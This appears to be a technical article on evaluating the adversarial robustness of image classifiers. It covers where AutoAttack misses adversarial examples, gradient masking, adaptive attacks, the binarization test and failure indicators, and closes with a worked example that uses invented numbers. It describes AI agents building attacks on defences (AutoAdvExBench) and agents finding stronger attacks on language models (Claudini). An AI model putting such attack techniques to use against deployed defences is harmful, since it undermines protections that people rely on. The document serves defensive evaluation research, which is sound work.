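These ranges bound the networks' robust accuracy. They don't measure how often AutoAttack misses adversarial examples, because Ladner and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for these networks. Given the range for the first network, if its accuracy under AutoAttack were 74%, the attack would have missed adversarial examples for at least 1.38% of the images. If its accuracy were 72%, the attack could have missed them for anywhere from 0% to 5.96% of the images.

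Widening the network at 2/255 more than doubled the timeouts. The wider network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower, but its range of possible robust accuracy contains the narrower network's whole range, so either network could be more robust. A timeout may only mean that a proof is hard to find, so a large range is not evidence of many hidden adversarial examples.

### Why these networks may not represent others

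The ranges at 8/255 are narrow, but the networks classify only about 57% of unaltered images correctly. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, which uses adversarial training, classifies 93.68% correctly, and 73.71% under AutoAttack with the same limit. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, a 2023 paper, compares certified and adversarial training directly. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training gave the lowest error both with and without an attack in nearly every setting. The exception was at an l-infinity limit of 8/255, where a fast version of IBP had slightly lower error under attack.

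The small gaps on certified networks may also result from their training. IBP penalises a network when the ranges inside it are too wide to rule out an error. This discourages sharp local changes in the margin, which can hide an adversarial example from a gradient attack. Adversarial training has no such penalty, so a gap of half a point on an IBP network doesn't imply a similar gap on an adversarially trained one.

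The opposite inference is also unsafe. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) note in *RobustBench* that certified accuracy is often far below robust accuracy, especially for models that were not trained to be provably robust. For this reason, their ranking lists only accuracy under attack.

### What a newer attack finds

Without proofs, a stronger attack can show that AutoAttack missed some adversarial examples but not how many remain. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack that temporarily lets the perturbation exceed its limit, epsilon. Each run has 150 steps, divided into five intervals of 30, and the perturbation may exceed epsilon during the first ten steps of each interval. When epsilon is 8/255, the temporary limit is 12/255 in the first interval, 10/255 in the second and 9/255 in the third, and it keeps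 shrinking towards 8/255.

After every step, the attack also moves a copy of the image back into the original ball and tests that copy. Only a misclassified copy counts as a success, so every adversarial example the attack reports stays within the usual limit. Leaving the ball can help when the margin rises along every short path inside it but a path outside avoids that rise.

Pan and colleagues tested 105 robust networks from RobustBench. Their attack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack on 95 of them: 54 of 60 for CIFAR-10, 28 of 30 for CIFAR-100 and 13 of 15 for ImageNet. On the 50 networks for which they list exact accuracies, the median difference was 0.09 percentage points, or about nine images in 10,000. The difference exceeded 0.3 points on only three networks, with a maximum of 0.71, and AutoAttack was slightly stronger on another three.

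On the leading CIFAR-10 network, the new attack gained this advantage with an average of 108 forward and 65 backward passes per image, compared with 5,810 and 1,431 for AutoAttack. When Pan and colleagues turned off the temporary limit, the network's accuracy under the new attack rose from 73.59% to 73.71%, the same as under AutoAttack.

They also checked whether AutoAttack missed images only because of its random seed. On one CIFAR-10 network, their attack broke every image that AutoAttack broke and 18 more. They ran AutoAttack on those 18 images with 100 different seeds. It failed in all 100 runs on ten of them, so by the 3/*n* rule its chance of success on each is below about 3% per run. On the other eight, it succeeded in 5% to 47% of runs.

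### What seventeen attacks find together

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) changed the loss instead in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*. Their Probability Margin Attack maximises the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. This loss correctly ranks the two altered CIFAR-10 images that cross-entropy ranked in the wrong order, at −0.10 for the image still classified correctly and 0.23 for the misclassified one.

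Combined with targeted APGD, the attack lowered AutoAttack's figure on all 29 networks they tested, by between 0.02 and 0.15 points, in a quarter of the running time. Xie and colleagues then combined 17 attacks on ten CIFAR-10 networks. Pan and colleagues tested the same ten, which allows a comparison:

| Developers of the network | AutoAttack | Pan and colleagues' attack | 17 attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|
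| Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 70.99% | 71.00% |
| Wang and colleagues, larger | 70.69% | 70.56% | 70.56% |
| Bai and colleagues | 68.06% | 67.35% | 67.07% |
| Cui and colleagues | 67.73% | 67.55% | 67.57% |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller | 67.31% | 67.21% | 67.20% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 70 layers | 66.58% | 66.51% | 66.52% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 66.11% | 66.08% | 66.04% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | 65.88% | 65.74% | 65.82% |
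| Huang and colleagues | 65.79% | 65.71% | 65.68% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 106 layers | 64.64% | 64.47% | 64.52% |

On nine of the ten networks, the last two columns differ by at most 0.08 points, although different teams designed the attacks. The last eight of the 17 attacks broke at most five more images on each of these nine networks. On the tenth, by Bai and colleagues, they broke 30 more, and the total gap is about one point. This network uses a third network to combine an accurate one with a robust one, so it is less typical of adversarial training than the others.

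This agreement suggests that gradient attacks have found nearly everything they can find on these networks. It doesn't show that few adversarial examples remain, because all 17 attacks follow gradients and may miss the same ones. AutoAttack and PGD also agreed on ten of the SoundnessBench networks, and both were wrong. The evidence therefore shows a miss of at least 0.12 points on the leading CIFAR-10 network but gives no useful upper limit.

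Changing AutoAttack's settings can affect the measured accuracy more than switching to a newer attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a less compute-intensive version of AutoAttack, which leaves out FAB and runs the gradient attacks for 40 steps instead of 100. The paper reports that the resulting accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. That difference is several times the typical gain from the newer attacks.

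### Failures outside the ball

Some studies report much larger failures in networks that do well under AutoAttack. In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) slightly transform the perturbation from Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step gradient attack before adding it to the image. Networks that withstand the original attack become vulnerable to this version. Amerehi and Healy conclude that defences may generalise poorly beyond the threats they were designed for.

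Such a result counts as a miss by AutoAttack only if the transformed perturbation stays within the same ball. Moving a perturbation sideways by a few pixels can meet this condition in the l-infinity norm, but enlarging it does not. Even much longer searches inside the ball gain only about 0.1 points on typical robust networks, so a single step inside it is unlikely to gain far more. The result is therefore better evidence of weakness to a different kind of perturbation than of a miss by AutoAttack.

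### Where the gap is several points

RobustBench publishes each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any accepted evaluation has found for it. The two figures are the same for 83 of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries. The second is lower by at most 0.13 percentage points for 11 entries, by 0.37 for one, and by between 2 and 11 for four.

The second figure can be out of date, because RobustBench relies partly on outside researchers to submit better results. For the leading CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench still lists 73.71% accuracy, although Pan and colleagues lowered it to 73.59%. That network, a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, was also first in the ranking that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used in June 2026. On CIFAR-100, the leading network has 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.66% under the best attack RobustBench lists,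 while Pan and colleagues lowered it to 42.57%.

The largest gap on CIFAR-10 belongs to the network with sudden jumps in its scores, where 30 restarts of Square Attack helped to lower accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. The other three large gaps belong to modified versions of existing robust networks. Two use MeanSparse, an operation that removes small deviations of the network's internal values from their average, and one adds a component based on a differential equation, called a neural ODE. The leading CIFAR-100 network also has a MeanSparse version:

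| Original network and modification | Original, AutoAttack | Modified, AutoAttack | Modified, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader, MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues, MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, neural ODE | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-100 leader, MeanSparse | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, all four modifications seem to make the network more robust, by 1 to 4.7 points. But under the best known attack, each modified network scores lower than the original does under AutoAttack. AutoAttack probably misses adversarial examples here because the modifications mask gradients. The successful attacks on MeanSparse used BPDA, and the one on the neural ODE network ran APGD on the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one.

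These gaps arose even though RobustBench excludes networks that are random, mostly have zero gradients, or run an optimisation for every prediction. Pan and colleagues' stronger general-purpose attack also missed adversarial examples for at least 2.9% of the test images on the MeanSparse version of Peng and colleagues' network, where it left accuracy at 71.85%.

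## How can an evaluator tell that an attack was too weak?

AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of the MeanSparse and neural ODE networks by several percentage points, and this was discovered only when someone built a better attack. An evaluator can also test an attack by running it on a problem where an adversarial example certainly exists. If the attack finds nothing there, its failure on the original network is little evidence that the network is robust.

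### Planting an example to test the attack

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned this idea into a procedure called the binarization test. Most classifiers have two parts. All the layers except the last turn the image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer, the readout, computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features. The test keeps the feature extractor, where most defences do their work, and replaces only the readout. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and an l-infinity limit of 8/255, it goes as follows:

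1. The evaluator draws 999 random points from inside the perturbation ball, keeping a gap of 5% of epsilon to its surface, and picks one random corner of the ball.
2. The feature extractor computes the features of the photograph, the inner points and the corner.
3. The evaluator fits a new readout with two classes, one for the photograph and the inner points and one for the corner. If no readout separates them perfectly, the evaluator skips this photograph.
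4. The evaluator shifts the decision boundary to 99.9% of the way from the nearest inner point to the corner, measured in the features, and scales the logits to the range of the original network's.
5. The original attack, with its original settings, tries to change the new classifier's answer for the photograph.

The corner lies within epsilon of the photograph and belongs to the other class, so at least one adversarial example exists. The test score is the share of photographs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. An attack needs a score of at least 0.95 to pass.

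Random sampling is the baseline. Zimmermann and colleagues tried 400 random points per photograph, half from inside the ball and half from its corners. If random points succeed about as often as the attack, the planted examples are too easy to find, and a high score doesn't show that the attack is strong. If the test is too hard, even a good attack fails. They recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the attack's score with the baseline.

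They applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. The other two had not yet been broken, and the test helped uncover the faults in their evaluations. In one evaluation, the attack scored 0.04 because some layers kept updating their internal statistics, which changed the network while the attack was running. With these layers frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the score rose to 1.0 and the network's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

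The other defence included a detector that rejects suspicious images. An attack on such a defence must also pass an inverted test, in which it must find a planted example that the detector does reject. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both versions. The published attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that targeted the classifier and the detector together scored 0.99, and reduced the defence's robustness from the reported 99% to below 12%.

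### What a passing score leaves open

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack moved images away from the class the network predicted rather than from the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test missed this fault because the binarized classifier is always right about the unaltered photograph. In the other evaluation, random sampling succeeded on more than 75% of the photographs, so the test was too easy.

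The test can also miss faults that involve more than two classes. Cross-entropy can favour the wrong images on a ten-class network but not on a two-class one, so an attack with this fault may still pass. AutoAttack's DLR losses need more than two classes, so an evaluator has to replace them and ends up testing a slightly different attack.

Passing the binarization test shows that an attack can work through the network's features, but not that it finds every error in the ball. The attack may still miss examples planted to resist strong attacks. The test trains its new readout to classify only random inner points correctly, so slopes in the features can still lead to the new example planted at a corner. But SoundnessBench trains every layer to remove the slopes that lead gradient attacks to an error. If an evaluator binarized one of those networks, the attack might find the new example easily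 and still miss the SoundnessBench one.

### Six indicators of attack failure

The binarization test works for any kind of attack but doesn't identify the fault. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, developed six automatic checks for gradient attacks, each with a suggested remedy:

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Approximate the faulty component in the backward pass (BPDA) |
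| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within a Euclidean distance of 0.001 | Average over many random versions |
| Silent success | The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last 10 steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
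| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute network but not the real one | Attack all parts of the defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found silent success, a programming error, in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four widely used libraries.

They reran the published evaluations of seven defences on 100 images each, and at least one indicator triggered for every defence. Applying the remedies reduced accuracies from between 32% and 95% to 9% or less. One defence, an ensemble of networks, had been tested with only 10 steps of PGD. The incomplete-optimisation indicator triggered on every image, and increasing the attack to 100 steps reduced accuracy from 48% to zero. No indicator triggered in their evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially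 trained one.

Even if none of the indicators triggers, a stronger attack may still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare this to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has no bugs.

### When Square Attack beats the gradient attacks

APGD is a white-box attack, so it has access to the network's gradients as well as the scores that Square Attack, a black-box attack, uses. If the gradients are informative, APGD should therefore do better than Square Attack. If Square Attack does better, it has found adversarial examples that APGD missed, usually because the gradients are masked or the APGD attack is faulty.

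*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of rounding a network's logits to very fine steps, which makes the gradient zero or undefined everywhere but barely affects an attack that compares scores.

According to Pintor and colleagues, RobustBench uses this comparison to flag an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack leaves a lower accuracy than FAB and both versions of APGD. The unstable TRADES network described earlier would trigger this flag.

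The flag doesn't necessarily mean that AutoAttack's combined figure is wrong. The same rule would flag the MNIST network built for verification, where Square Attack was the strongest single attack, yet the combined figure was at most 0.64 points too high.

This check can also miss serious masking. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack typically leaves accuracy about 10 points higher than the full ensemble does. If masking weakened the gradient attacks by five points, they would usually still beat Square Attack, and the check would not detect the masking. It would also fail if all the attacks missed the same examples. Comparing the attacks image by image is more sensitive, because even one image that only Square Attack breaks shows that the gradient attacks missed an adversarial example.

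### Attacks designed for one defence

When an attack shows signs of being weak, the usual next step is an adaptive attack, which is designed around how the particular defence works. By 2020, developers of nearly all new defences included an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them, using only known techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

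One of the 13 was k-Winners-Take-All, the defence used in the network whose scores jump suddenly. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image can switch many units on or off at once. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps and saw the loss fluctuate without reliably improving. They then plotted the margin along a random direction and found plateaus separated by jumps, even though the plot covered changes of at most 0.1%.

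They therefore estimated the average slope over a wider region, using 20,000 random perturbations at every step. A run of 100 steps takes at least two million evaluations per image, but it reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training without the defence would have given a more robust network.

Breaking another defence required a different attack objective. The defence added noise to each image and rejected the image if the logits changed unusually. Ordinary attacks produced images that were either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, and the defence could detect both. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an unaltered image of another class and searched for a perturbation that made the attacked image's logits match those of the chosen image. When they averaged over the noise,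 this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the altered images, compared with the 71.4% its developers had claimed.

### Automating the search for an attack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automates part of the work with a program that combines known techniques. The program first tries removing layers from the network or approximating their gradients, and keeps the version that is easiest to attack. Then it tries 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats until one combination is left. It normally builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each one for the images on which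 the earlier ones failed.

On 10 of 24 defences, the program found adversarial examples for between 3.0% and 50.8% more of the test images than AutoAttack did. The gains depended strongly on the type of defence:

| Defence | Epsilon | AutoAttack | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 4/255 | 64.91% | 17.70% |
| Random transformations of the image | 4/255 | 22.30% | 12.14% |
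| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 0.03 | 77.64% | 26.87% |
| Adversarial training, Carmon and colleagues | 8/255 | 59.53% | 59.51% |
| Adversarial training, Sehwag and colleagues | 8/255 | 57.14% | 57.16% |

The program needed a longer time limit per image than normal to get the result in the first row. With the normal limit, it reached only 63.56%. With the longer limit, the search took 26 hours and the resulting attack took 38 hours, compared with under three hours for AutoAttack.

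For the unconstrained-attack indicator, Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a perturbation limit. It failed on three or four of ten images for the networks by Carmon and colleagues and by Sehwag and colleagues, and on all ten for the network by Stutz and colleagues. They considered all three evaluations unreliable, but the automated search gained almost nothing on the first two networks and about 51 points on the third. A few failures without a limit may therefore reveal a flaw in the attack that matters little within 8/255, while failure on every image is a serious warning.

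In some cases, people still found stronger attacks than the program did. When Yao and colleagues removed the method that had worked best against one k-Winners-Take-All network, the program found a substitute that reduced the network's accuracy to 2.31%, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16%. The program can recombine techniques in its collection, but experts have to add new ones.

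AI agents can read a defence's code and write an attack for it, so they don't need a fixed collection of techniques. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack succeeded if it reduced accuracy to less than half its original value. The agent had to complete four stages in order. Of the 51 published defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running, made 22 differentiable, completed a single gradient step on 13 and built a full attack for 11. It failed on most of them before it had a usable gradient, often because the code was complicated or outdated. When gradients existed but pointed the wrong way, it never solved the problem.

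The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Later models are much more capable, so these figures probably understate what an evaluator could achieve now. For language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that developed attacks stronger than over 30 existing methods, and proposes this kind of search as the minimum test for any defence.

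### One evaluation from start to finish

The following example uses invented numbers. A developer puts a small network that cleans up images in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The combination classifies 880 of 1,000 test images correctly. Under AutoAttack with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, it still classifies 620 of the 1,000 correctly, or 62.0%.

The evaluator first plots accuracy against the search budget:

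| Attack | Small budget | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, from 1 to 100 runs | 71.0% | 68.2% | 66.1% |
| Square Attack, from 500 to 50,000 queries | 72.5% | 66.0% | 62.9% |

Both curves are still falling at the largest budget, so the 62.0% partly depends on when the search stopped. A plot against epsilon looks worse, because APGD fails on some images even with epsilon at 1, which lets it replace the whole image.

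Next, the evaluator compares AutoAttack's results image by image. The gradient attacks broke 210 images and Square Attack broke 220, with 170 in common. The gradient attacks therefore missed adversarial examples for 50 images that Square Attack broke. The evaluator can also use the overlap to estimate how many vulnerable images both missed, but the estimate will probably be too low. The capture-recapture formula from ecology gives 210 × 220 / 170, or about 272 vulnerable images, only 12 more than the 260 already found. It assumes that the two kinds of attack fail independently, but images that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

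In the binarization test, AutoAttack's gradient attacks find 58% of the planted examples and random sampling finds 3%. Since 58% is well short of 95%, the evaluator looks for the component that obstructs the attacks. The cleaning network is the most likely cause. It barely changes the image, so the evaluator uses BPDA to skip the network in the backward pass.

The adapted attack finds 98% of the planted examples. On the original network, accuracy is 41.0% after one run and 40.5% after 100, so more restarts now make little difference. The attack breaks 217 images that AutoAttack missed, far more than the 12 suggested by the overlap, and neither attack breaks the remaining 403. If the adapted attack had not helped, the evaluator could have tried other losses, an automated search, or an attack by someone who had no part in developing the defence.

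If the network is small enough, a verifier can then check the 403 remaining images. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, this takes at most 4.7 days on one machine. Suppose the verifier proves that 150 images have no adversarial example, finds adversarial examples for three and runs out of time on the other 250. Robust accuracy on the 1,000 test images is then between 15.0% and 40.0%.

A report on this evaluation could use the following wording:

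The attacker can read the network's weights and change each colour value by up to 8/255. Without an attack, the network classifies 88.0% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Standard AutoAttack and 100 runs of APGD, each with 100 steps, together reduce this to 40.3%. The APGD runs treat the cleaning network as the identity in the backward pass. In the binarization test, this version of APGD finds 98% of planted examples, compared with 3% for random sampling. A verifier with 1,000 seconds per image finds adversarial examples for a further 0.3% of the images, proves that none exist for 15.0%, and leaves the remaining 25.0% undecided.

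Without a verifier, an evaluator could report that robust accuracy on these images is at most 40.3%. Calling the network "40.3% robust" would mean claiming that none of the 403 surviving images has an adversarial example. The report should also give the versions of the network and the attack code, so others can repeat the test. Any claim beyond these 1,000 images should include a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way.
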